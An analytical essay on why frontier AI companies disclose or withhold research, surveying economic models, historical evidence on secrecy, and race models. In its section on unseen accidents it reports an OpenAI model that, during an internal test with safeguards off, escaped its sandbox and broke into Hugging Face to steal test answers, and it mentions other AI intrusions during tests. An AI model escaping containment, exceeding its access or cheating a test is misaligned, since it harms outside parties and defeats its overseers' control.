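The process stops early if disclosure is costly. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a company will then publish only results above some threshold. In the example, if publishing costs the equivalent of 10 points, companies scoring below 20 stay silent. A company scoring exactly 20 would be left with 10 after paying the cost, the same as the average score of the silent companies. A cost of 30 raises the threshold to 60, and at a cost of 50 nobody publishes. Customers can't tell whether a silent company has a terrible score or a middling one that wasn't worth publishing.

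Research methods fit this pattern even less well than safety scores. The better a training method is, the more rivals would gain by copying it, so a company has more to lose by disclosing it. A company may publish its second-best methods and keep the best, so its silence could be a sign of success. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) similarly finds that more advanced laboratories withhold evidence of danger more often, for fear of provoking a rival.

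Unravelling also requires outsiders to know that a company has something to reveal. If a company says nothing about how its model performs on a test of biological knowledge, outsiders can't tell whether the result was alarming or the company never ran the test. A rule requiring companies to list the tests they had run, without the results, would remove that ambiguity at little commercial cost.

Customers must also draw the right conclusion, and many don't. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, had people make decisions over ten rounds in each of three tasks and let them delegate any decision to an AI system from a pool that included bad ones. When most of the systems were bad and participants weren't told which, they delegated too many decisions. When they could see every system's quality, they delegated too few. They gave only about 58% of decisions to systems that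 were right 90% of the time, and lost about a fifth of what they could have earned. Showing them only an accuracy score improved their choices considerably.

These conditions suggest that AI companies will feel pressure to publish their scores on well-known public benchmarks, because most developers run them, publishing a score takes almost no effort, and customers notice when one is missing. The pressure should be weaker for internal safety tests, which meet none of these conditions.

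### Announcing progress to deter a rival

A company may also want its rivals to know how far it has got, because a rival that thinks it has lost might give up. Two working papers from 2026 examine this motive. Ding, Kocourek and Kováč work out when news of progress discourages a rival from continuing its research. Shao, Wu and Zhang study milestones that show both that a technology is feasible, which encourages the rival, and that the announcing firm is further ahead, which discourages it. They find that firms disclose when the discouragement is stronger.

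*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) presents an earlier version of the first model. Two firms compete for a patent that takes two breakthroughs to win. At every moment, each firm chooses how hard to work, and its cost rises with the square of its effort. A firm that has made its first breakthrough can prove it without revealing how, as a phone maker might by releasing a video of a working prototype.

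The effect on the rival depends on the rival's own progress. In the simplest case, where the firms can see each other's progress and value later money as much as money now, Kocourek's equations imply that a firm with no breakthrough cuts its effort by about 30% when its rival makes one, while a firm with one breakthrough raises its effort by about 76% when its rival catches up. If progress is private, each firm already suspects the other may have succeeded, so an announcement should change effort by less.

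A firm therefore wants to announce a breakthrough only if its rival is probably still behind and likely to stay there. Kocourek found that firms announce at once when research is hard and never when it is easy. At intermediate difficulty, each firm wants the other to announce first, because the firm that hasn't announced then keeps its own progress secret for the rest of the race. At every level of difficulty, firms made higher profits when they could choose whether to disclose than when a rule forced or prevented disclosure. This comparison counts only the two firms' profits and omits the effects on people who would use the invention.

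Kocourek assumes that an announcement leaks no technical knowledge, but in practice it often does. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* weighs two effects of disclosure. News that a firm has become more efficient discourages its competitor, but the competitor also becomes more efficient by copying what it can. Willingness to disclose can also change during a race. *Dynamic R&D competition under uncertainty and strategic disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2021) models a race in which nobody knows how hard the first stage is and firms earn a reward for declaring success at each stage. In this model, firms are willing to disclose a first-stage solution early on, later withhold it, and finally drop out.

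News of progress seems unlikely to deter rivals in frontier AI, because the leading developers are closely matched and have the money to respond. Ding notes that such news discourages a rival only when the lead is too large to overcome. In one recent case, OpenAI reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Deterrence may work better on smaller companies, which could decide that training their own large model is hopeless.

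Even when it works, disclosure meant to deter rivals reveals little that others can use. A company that wants to scare off its rivals will show what its model can do but not how it built the model. In the disclosure test, r is large because the rival gives up, but the rival's loss reduces s, and others avoid duplicating work only by abandoning the research. Society could therefore easily lose from such an announcement.

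### How open an AI company chooses to be

In recent economic models of AI companies, openness is a commercial choice, and in several it depends on what else the company sells. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) describes a trade-off between selling access now and letting outsiders improve the model. A small company has few products that would benefit from those improvements, so it sells access. A company that owns most of the possible applications doesn't need outside help. Companies in between are the most likely to release their weights.

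Habibi's data on major model releases support part of this. Every 10 points by which a new model led the best open model on a 100-point benchmark was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that its developer would release it openly. Large technology companies were more likely to release models openly than other businesses. An interviewee in *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) gave an explanation from experience that matches Teece's point about complementary assets: big companies have other services to sell, but for small ones "the model itself is all they have". Meta also has other services to sell, yet it withheld the weights of Muse Spark, a model it launched in April 2026.

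Open models also change what a secret is worth. Over the period that *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) covers, the capability gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model roughly halved, and the leaders' models lost value faster. The paper values the benefit to developers who build on open-weight models at 18% of annual paid revenue by one method and 49% by another. These estimates are too far apart to give a reliable figure for s, but they suggest that s is large compared with what the leaders earn.

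*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of pricing and openness together. In it, an established developer sets a fee and decides how much technical information to share with a customer that builds a product on its model. A competitor arrives in the second period. Shared information makes the first model cheaper to adapt, but it also helps the customer switch to the competitor. The customer's experience makes switching less attractive, since it has learned the quirks of the first model.

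The developer's best level of openness falls and then rises as learning from that experience becomes more important. If learning matters little, the customer will leave anyway, so the developer shares everything and charges a high fee while it can. If it matters somewhat more, the developer keeps the high fee but restricts information to stop the customer from switching. If it matters a great deal, the developer charges a low fee to get the customer started and can be fairly open, because experience will keep the customer loyal.

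A law requiring full openness would upset the low-fee strategy. The competitor would become so attractive that the developer could no longer keep its customer, so the developer would raise its fee at once. The customer would then invest less in adapting the model, despite having more information. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the loss outweighs the later benefit of easier switching. The trap can disappear if customers can take their experience with them to a new model, so a regulator could make an openness rule safer by first making it easier to switch. The trap is a theoretical possibility that depends on certain conditions, and Xu and colleagues do not estimate how often real markets meet them.

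A rule that requires only partial openness can also do harm. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes an earlier economic model in which partial openness leads the first companies that adapt an AI model to put less work into it, so that they can compete better with later adapters. In that economic model, developers, adapters and consumers all end up worse off than if the AI model had been completely closed.

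These commercial models mostly leave out h. Commey's model focuses on it and compares four policies: restricted access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. The h in the disclosure test should include only harm that withholding would have prevented, and Commey's model shows how to calculate this. Sophisticated attackers may steal a restricted model, copy it using its answers, or find a foreign equivalent. In Commey's illustrative figures, they get a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, while ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. On these figures, 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack the capability after one year of restriction. Immediate release would therefore help a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers, but it would also help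 amateurs who would otherwise have had no access.

Under his full set of illustrative figures, early access for defenders ranks slightly ahead of open weights with safeguards, and restricted access ranks third. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) also favours giving defenders a head start, because giving both sides the same model leaves defenders no safer than before. It finds that a laboratory would choose to give defenders this head start of its own accord.

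Commey then varied 13 of the inputs across 2,048 combinations. Open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, restricted access in 18.3% and almost unrestricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. Restricted access did best in 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. The inputs that affected the ranking most included the general benefits of access and the risk that a controlled system would fail, for example because someone broke into the developer's servers. Both mattered at least as much as how quickly attackers could find a substitute.

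## What withholding costs others: the evidence

Commey's percentages, like most figures in the economic models, rest on assumed inputs. The real cost of secrecy is hard to measure because people tend to keep their most valuable work secret, and valuable work attracts more follow-up whenever it comes out. A simple comparison of secret and published inventions could therefore make secrecy look harmless. Economists avoid this problem by studying cases where secrecy or access changed for an outside reason, such as a war or a new law. These natural experiments give good evidence of duplicated work and slower follow-on research, though none concerns AI. The case for costs more particular to AI, such as hidden accidents and concentrated power, rests on a few incidents and a good deal of argument.

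### Duplicated work

Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office by two hours with his telephone application. American patent law long made such duplication more likely, because the patent office kept applications secret until it granted a patent. That took about three and a half years on average in 2000, and the office never published failed applications. Under the American Inventors Protection Act, it began publishing applications after 18 months by default, with those filed on 29 November 2000.

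*Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) used this change to test whether earlier publication stops people from repeating one another's work. It counted how often examiners objected to a later application because an earlier patent already covered the idea or made it obvious. It mainly compared patents filed in the month before the cutoff with those filed in the month after, all by inventors who had not sought protection abroad. Those filed after the cutoff blocked about 10 to 13% fewer claims at the US office and 5 to 10% fewer at the European one. Two other methods also showed reductions, and the estimates from all three ranged from 2.9% to 14.3%.

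This is strong evidence that secrecy causes duplication, but it does not show what share of all research secrecy wastes, because the count includes only duplicates that somebody finished and tried to patent. Inventors who filed only in the United States could also still opt for secrecy, so a rule without exceptions might have reduced duplication more. But most of the duplication continued despite earlier publication, so the assumption in the worked example that publishing the training method would save rivals the whole cost of finding it themselves looks optimistic.

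Some duplication is useful. A second team may catch the first team's mistake or find a better method, and a mathematician may find a more enlightening proof of something an unreleased model has already proved. Duplication is most wasteful when both teams do the same thing, such as running an experiment that was bound to fail.

### Slower follow-on research

The 18-month rule also led inventors to build on each other's work sooner. In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) studied 316,563 US applications that each had a matching application in Europe, where the patent office had always published after 18 months. After the change, the US patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years, and the citations arrived about a quarter sooner. New patents also became less similar to the most closely related patents and more similar to distantly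 related ones, as one would expect if inventors were avoiding repetition and borrowing from a wider range of work. In the 2023 version, Hegde and colleagues estimate that the law brought publication forward by about a year and a half.

Patenting rose by about 6% under the rule, and firms whose applications were published an extra 16 months sooner increased their research spending by 4%, although twenty-six Nobel laureates had warned the US Senate that the rule would harm inventors and reduce the flow of inventions. But these firms could still get patents, and could later claim royalties from anyone who copied their inventions between publication and grant. A company forced to publish an AI training method would usually have no such protection. The study therefore does not rule out that compulsory disclosure would discourage AI research.

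From July 1940, the US patent office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret. Inventors had no right of appeal, and from 1941 they faced up to two years in prison for disobeying. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders, on inventions as varied as radar and synthetic materials, and granted no patent while an order was in force. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the way this wartime programme ended to study the effects of government-imposed secrecy. Officials cancelled nearly all the remaining orders together on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months.

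Gross compared secret patents with ordinary ones of the same type and year, then looked at how the difference changed with the length of secrecy. Among inventors without a war research contract, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those from 1940. The gap came mainly from inventions filed three or four years afterwards and then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make people permanently forget the original ideas.

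He found no effect across the whole sample, and none among the war contractors. A result that appears in only one group calls for caution, but this one has a plausible explanation, because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with trusted firms. If that explains the difference, limited sharing avoided much of the harm. The data also miss some of the early follow-on work, because the patent office did not require patents to list earlier inventions until 1947.

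The orders had commercial effects too. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. Terms from secret patents were almost entirely missing in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 they were no less common than terms from other patents. Small firms that received many orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. Part of this harm came from losing patent rights and sales, which a company that chooses secrecy does not suffer.

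The sequencing of the human genome allows a cleaner comparison, though it involved restricted use rather than secrecy. In 2001, the private firm Celera published a draft that included 1,682 genes the public Human Genome Project had not yet sequenced. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research, but companies needed a licence to develop products from it. This restriction ended for each gene once the public project sequenced it, and the project had sequenced all of them by 2003. *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) found that these genes had an average of 1.2 scientific publications by 2009, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of them were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

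The public project had targeted some medically important genes first, so Celera's genes may already have been less promising. To address this, Williams also compared Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. Earlier scientific interest did not predict which group a gene fell into. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers per year, but years later scientists still knew less about the 2003 group, by about as much as one lost year of research would explain. Across her methods, Williams estimates that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

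In principle, Celera and a drug company could have avoided this loss by agreeing on a licence before the drug company began its research, as Scotchmer recommended. Such agreements seem uncommon. Williams cites a study in which only 23% of licences in chemicals and pharmaceuticals came before the research. She also points out that her estimate leaves out any benefit from Celera's taking part. The public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera entered the race, and Celera might have stayed out without the prospect of exclusive rights.

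The First World War cut scientists off from research in enemy countries. Journals arrived late, organisers cancelled conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* that the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85%. Citations to the enemy's pre-war research did not fall in the same way, so scientists probably hadn't seen the new work, rather than leaving out foreign names from patriotism.

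Iaria and colleagues then compared fields that had relied on the enemy's best research with fields that had relied on research at home. American biochemists had depended on work from abroad and American biologists had not, and the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Losing access to the top 1% of research did at least twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3% or 5%, and the most productive scientists lost the most output. The war disrupted science in many other ways, but the results held up when they left out chemists, who did much of the weapons work, and allowed for changes that affected one whole side of the war or a whole field.

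### Real losses and shifted profits

Profit that only moves from one developer to another cancels out in the disclosure test, but company accounts don't separate these transfers from real gains and losses. When a firm's rivals do more research, the firm may learn from them and lose customers to them at the same time.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated these effects by using two measures of how close firms were to each other. Firms that patent in the same fields can learn from each other, and firms that sell in the same industries compete for customers. A 2010 draft gives the example of IBM, Apple, Intel and Motorola, which all worked on similar technology, but only IBM and Apple competed in personal computers, and only Intel and Motorola in semiconductors. Differences like these make it possible to estimate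 separately any gain to a firm when its technological neighbours spend more on research and any loss when its competitors do. To make sure that firms were not all responding to the same new opportunity, Bloom and colleagues used changes in research spending caused by state and federal tax breaks.

*Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019), which uses data up to 2015, estimates that an extra dollar of research returns 58% a year to society but only 14% to the firm that paid for it. Firms did lose business to their rivals' research, but they gained much more by learning from one another.

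The gap of 44 percentage points comes mostly from knowledge that spread beyond the firms that produced it, in an economy where firms already kept many secrets, so it does not measure the loss from secrecy. The estimates indicate how much society could lose if firms became better at keeping their knowledge secret, as frontier AI developers have since 2019. They are averages over all kinds of public companies, and nobody has made a comparable estimate for frontier developers.

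For AI, the costs to count are therefore wasted effort, delayed or missed discoveries, and physical or financial damage. Sales lost to a rival would matter to society only if weaker competition let the rival raise prices enough that some people stopped using AI for things they valued.

### How far genes and patents resemble AI

Secrecy probably affects AI in the same direction as in the historical studies, but there is little reason to expect the same percentages. It should do less harm in AI for several reasons. Even without publications, frontier developers learn a good deal about each other by hiring each other's staff and studying each other's products. The four-month gap between closed and downloadable models suggests that methods, or substitutes for them, spread quickly. There are often several ways to improve a model, whereas a gene has only one sequence, so a company that needed one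 of Celera's had no alternative. AI systems are also making rediscovery faster by running experiments that used to take a team months.

Other differences suggest that withholding does more harm in AI than in the settings studied. A delay of a year and a half, short for a drug company, is very long in AI, where a method may be obsolete before an embargo ends. Frontier developers also withhold research at the very top of the field, the kind that mattered most in the study of the First World War. Gross mentions that inventors have incentives to avoid reading other people's patents and to reveal as little as possible in their own. AI researchers read each other's papers eagerly, so publication should help them more than it helps inventors.

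The loss also depends on whether the people cut off could have used the work. A university with a few hundred chips can't do much with a method for training a model on a hundred thousand, so withholding the method mainly holds back other large developers. But the university could immediately use findings about how models behave, or a proof or new material found by a model. I expect withholding these results to cause the largest follow-on losses, even though companies and journalists pay more attention to training methods.

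### Safety methods that rivals lack

If a company doesn't share a method for making models safer, its rivals may release models that are more dangerous than they needed to be, and the public bears the harm. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls this "safety hoarding" and suggests several reasons for it. A company may want customers to see it as the only safe developer, or want a head start if regulation tightens. It may also have found a method that is too expensive to use, and want to avoid being asked why it isn't using it.

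The evidence that companies keep some safety research private is fairly good, but it consists of personal accounts. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work "isn't published" and that it should do more to get the work out. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that most of its research on extreme risks is published. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled pushback on several projects against publishing such work. Two Anthropic researchers described a fairly free policy in which teams weigh the value of a paper against the effort of writing it.

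The essay's author is much less sure about motives, and thinks lack of time and the small size of many improvements probably explain most of the unpublished work. A reader also objected that companies gain little commercially from withholding a method that prevents only catastrophes. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files, the reader argued, but have little reason to pay one supplier extra for a lower risk of global catastrophe, since they would bear only a tiny share of the harm. The author replied that the two kinds of safety often overlap, because a model that secretly diverts computing power is a nuisance to its owner and a warning of something worse.

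The closest comparison is with driverless cars. In an April 2025 study that the essay describes, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry and found that companies treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. One interviewee called data "the new gold". Another complained that cars from different companies repeatedly collect the same data around the San Francisco Bay Area. Companies also feared that shared data would reveal how they designed their systems. But a driverless-car company must show that its cars are safe before it can sell rides, so safety knowledge determines who gets to market. AI developers have faced no equally strict test, so they have less to gain from hoarding safety knowledge.

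None of this evidence measures the harm, which would require identifying a withheld method, showing that a rival would have adopted it, and estimating the accidents it would have prevented. Withholding may also have some benefits, since it forces each company to build a safety team that understands the methods it uses. The harm is easier to trace when a company hides a known defect in its own product. General Motors knew for about ten years that a faulty ignition switch could cut the engine and disable the airbags before it recalled the cars. It paid compensation for 399 claims, 124 of them for deaths. An AI developer that hid a dangerous test result would be in a similar position.

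### Accidents outsiders cannot see

In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal OpenAI test. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. The model escaped from its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and targeted Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Underhill (2026), in *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test*, reported OpenAI's statement that its models had done this autonomously.

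Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and said it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI identified itself on 21 July (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*). For at least those five days, Hugging Face and everyone else defending similar systems did not know whose model was responsible. The delay might have been much more serious if the model had still been loose.

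Withholding was only partly to blame for the incident. OpenAI would have needed to test the model before a release too, and releasing it untested could have been worse. The general danger was also public knowledge. In May, researchers had published ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks based on real software flaws, and reported that Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. But outsiders had no notice that OpenAI was running a model with its safeguards off in an environment it could escape from. Only one of the three intrusions that Anthropic's models carried out during internal tests involved an unreleased model, which suggests that poor containment matters more than whether a model has been released.

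Willison saw the incident as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Defenders are at a disadvantage when they can't use a model as strong as the attacker's, and the attack here came from an accident inside a well-resourced company. This argument supports giving selected defenders early access, one of the policies in Commey's model, more than it supports general release.

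These cases prove that internal use can harm outsiders, but they cannot show how often it does. The public learned of the Hugging Face breach because the victim noticed and reported it. If a model damages only its developer's own systems, or quietly interferes with research there, no outside victim can report it, so the number of published incidents is a minimum.

### Policy made without the facts

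Lawmakers and officials may write worse rules if they don't know what models can do or how companies use them. Anthropic's February risk report could have misled them, because its claims about automated research did not cover the strongest model in use at the company. Outside researchers who can't see companies' work may repeat it, or may neglect an obvious problem because they assume a company is already studying it.

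The reasoning behind this cost is sound, but the evidence is weak because no study compares the decisions of well-informed and poorly informed AI regulators. It is much easier to show that officials lacked a fact than to show that they would have acted differently with it. More information from companies would not always fix the problem. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, the model was already on sale, and the dispute was over evidence that officials had but did not publish.

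### Concentration of power

A company that keeps its best model to itself could use it to build a better one and pull further ahead. If the model were also good at business, hacking or political persuasion, the company's advantage would spread well beyond AI. Stix and colleagues worry that a company could gather this kind of power without outsiders noticing, because the usual signs, such as hiring thousands of people, would be missing. *On closed-door AI safety research* adds that the developer that pulls ahead might have low safety standards.

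A shift in profit can be neutral, but a shift in power is not, because a company or government that no longer needs to bargain with anyone can make decisions that leave most people worse off and that they may be unable to reverse. A small chance of this would be a large expected harm, which would count in favor of disclosure in the disclosure test.

So far, there is little sign that withholding has let one developer pull far ahead of the others. Several companies have models of similar strength, and the unreleased Model 2 was only about a month ahead of Anthropic's public model on the company's own index. Model 2's larger lead on Anthropic's internal research problems is more worrying, because research ability would make a lead grow. Outsiders do not regularly see the figures on internal models that Charnock and colleagues want companies to report, so they might not learn of a dangerous concentration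 until it was hard to undo.

Disclosure can concentrate power instead of spreading it. Publishing a training method helps those who already own enough chips to use it, which may strengthen a few large companies against everyone else. Telling a government about a powerful model reduces its developer's freedom to act alone, but gives officials an advantage over the public and other countries.

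## When disclosure itself does harm

Some work does more good if it stays secret, even after counting the duplicated effort and lost research. In the disclosure test, this happens when h, the harm from misuse or a faster race, outweighs the gains. For example, during the race for the atomic bomb in 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists tested graphite that contained impurities, judged it unsuitable and relied on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much this delayed Germany, since at least one German scientist suspected the impurities, but Fermi's paper would have shown the Germans that pure graphite worked.

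A developer that is unsure whether to publish a result has good reason to wait, because it can publish later but cannot take back a result once it is published. The risk that someone publishes a dangerous result by mistake grows when several laboratories hold it. If ten laboratories independently assess a dangerous finding, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmless and publishing it, the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A laboratory that is alone in wanting to publish should therefore doubt its own judgement.

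### Bostrom's analysis of openness

The best-known analysis of these harms in AI is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). When he wrote it, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Because so much was already public, he expected more openness to do only a little good in the short run. The gain would probably be larger now that developers publish less.

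Bostrom worried about the final stages of a race to build AI far more capable than people. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them end up near the front. He imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can take the six months, but one with a two-month lead could do so only by letting a less careful rival overtake it. The same problem arises if safety makes a system slower. In his example, a safe system runs at a hundredth of the speed of an unsafe one, which only a developer with a long lead could accept.

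Bostrom also sees long-run benefits in openness. A close race makes it less likely that one small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Outside experts can also correct a developer's optimism, which matters more for safety than for capability because a developer gets constant feedback on whether its system works and much less on whether it is safe. Bostrom still thought that losing the option to slow down probably outweighed these benefits for anyone who gives future generations the same weight as people alive today. He viewed openness more favorably from the perspective of someone who cares mainly about people now living, since they would gain from faster progress and wider sharing of its benefits.

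His conclusions differ by what a developer is open about:

- **Science and source code** are the riskiest to share late in a race. Sharing them early costs less, because they would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. But a developer that can close up later has not made a believable promise to share the final results.
- **Safety techniques** are good to share, as long as they do not give away much else.
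- **Capabilities** are a mixed case. Knowing what AI can do helps governments and the public to prepare, but it may also make the race fiercer.
- **Goals and plans** are generally good to share, because rivals who expect to benefit from each other's success have less reason to cut corners.

Bostrom called the analysis preliminary and put no numbers on it. Its central argument works only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety, and a leader might prefer to use it to get further ahead. He also noted that openness could make different developers' systems more alike, so that they share the same flaws. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms are also more likely to race to deploy their technologies too early when those technologies are more similar.

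### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Bostrom's mixed verdict on capabilities rests partly on a mathematical model he helped develop. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed in *Racing to the Precipice* that teams may take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, even if they learn nothing about each other's methods.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's success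 as no better than a disaster.

Take two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, and suppose at first that neither knows any team's capability, including its own. Both then choose the same safety level, and each has an even chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now has a 1% risk of disaster. This cancels the gain, so both teams take full precautions.

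If each team knows only its own capability, its best strategy is to set its safety level at half that capability. A strong team expects to win, so it can be careful, while a weak team takes more risk. The winner is dangerous only when both teams are weak, and the overall risk of disaster is 33%.

If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. If it chooses a safety level above 0.3, the other team can overtake it by dropping precautions, and would rather do that than lose because it would still have some chance of success. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, leaving a 70% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 42%.

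The formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams under other assumptions:

| Importance of capability, µ | Enmity, e | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but an AI company can hardly avoid learning what its own model can do, so the practical choice is between the last two columns. In the bottom row, sharing the information makes the race safer. With enmity at 0.5, the losing team still gets half the value of its rival's success, so a lead of 0.3 is enough for a safety level of 0.6. Teams that know only their own capability are also more dangerous when capability matters less, because even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.67.

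Going from two teams to five also raises the risk from 42% to 67% when µ = 2, e = 1 and capabilities are public. This is a reason to worry about publishing training methods, which could bring new competitors into the race.

### Assumptions that reverse the result

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck in its model of two states racing for a military technology. A number called decisiveness sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. By the paper's formula, a lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20.

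In this model, making capabilities public reduces competition between states that learn they are far apart, but leads states that learn they are close to cut corners to win. When decisiveness is low, luck matters more and cutting corners gains a state less, so the reduction in competition outweighs the added corner-cutting. In an example with enmity at 0.9, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only when decisiveness is above about 6.

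Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with history. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States could not check and believed it was behind, so it built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40, and discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. Albert Einstein wrote that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". But in satellites the rivals really were close, and the public launch of Sputnik made the United States speed up. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and avoided provoking a race. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they are weak evidence that it is right.

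A lead in frontier AI currently seems unlikely to decide the race, because the leading developers have repeatedly overtaken each other. That could change if a model became so good at AI research that a small lead grew by itself. Public knowledge of capabilities would then be most dangerous when governments most wanted it.

In both models, the teams choose their safety level once, so they cannot slow down when a rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI gets too far ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Each firm can hold back as long as the other does, and race if it sees the other racing. A firm that can hide its internal progress until deployment can build a lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive.

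How much delay the firms can tolerate in seeing each other's progress depends on the danger. If the danger is slight, they race even when they can see everything, and if it is severe enough, they can keep holding back however long the delay. Between these extremes, restraint works only up to a maximum delay. With a constant hazard and the profit and discount rates from one of the paper's illustrations, cutting the hazard by a third shortens that maximum by about 85%. When the danger is lower, firms gain less from holding back together, so they need to see each other's progress sooner.

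*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies racing firms that can stop but can't resume. If a firm can quickly see that its rival has stopped, it stops too once the danger is high enough. If it finds out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. But faster news can do harm when the firms only partly trust each other to act rationally, because each may then wait for the other to stop first.

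Companies can also disclose how careful they are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. With more firms in the race, a larger share of resources goes to speed. Beyond a certain number, firms race even though they expect winning to do them more harm than good, because a rival's disaster would hurt them anyway. But if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and putting more resources into safety, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. An announcement alone would not be enough, so this is an argument for disclosing evidence that rivals can check, such as how much computing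 power a company gives to safety work.

*The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which a leader gets a laggard to give up one kind of technology by sharing other discoveries with it. The pact can hold without outside enforcement, but only under some conditions.

Much of this work takes as given how much rivals can see of one another, as Ding points out about Emery-Xu and colleagues, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and *The simple game theory of AI race*, a 2026 working paper by Biais, Landier and Vives. In practice, companies choose what to show. For now, the case for letting frontier developers see each other's capabilities seems stronger than the case against, because they are competing over years and several of their leaders have said they would like to slow down together. In these models, there is no similar reason to publish training methods, except as part of a bargain.

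### Attack and defence

Misuse is a separate source of harm from the race. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that whether publishing a piece of AI research helps attackers or defenders more depends on who would have had the knowledge anyway, who can use it, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard it is to spread that defence to everyone who needs it.

Disclosing a software flaw to its maker often does more good than harm. The maker can write one patch and send it to millions of machines at little cost, and attackers who already knew about the flaw can no longer use it. A researcher can reduce the remaining danger by telling the maker first and the public later. Ding notes that Anthropic did this with the unpatched flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found. The case for disclosure is weaker for old factory or hospital equipment that nobody updates.

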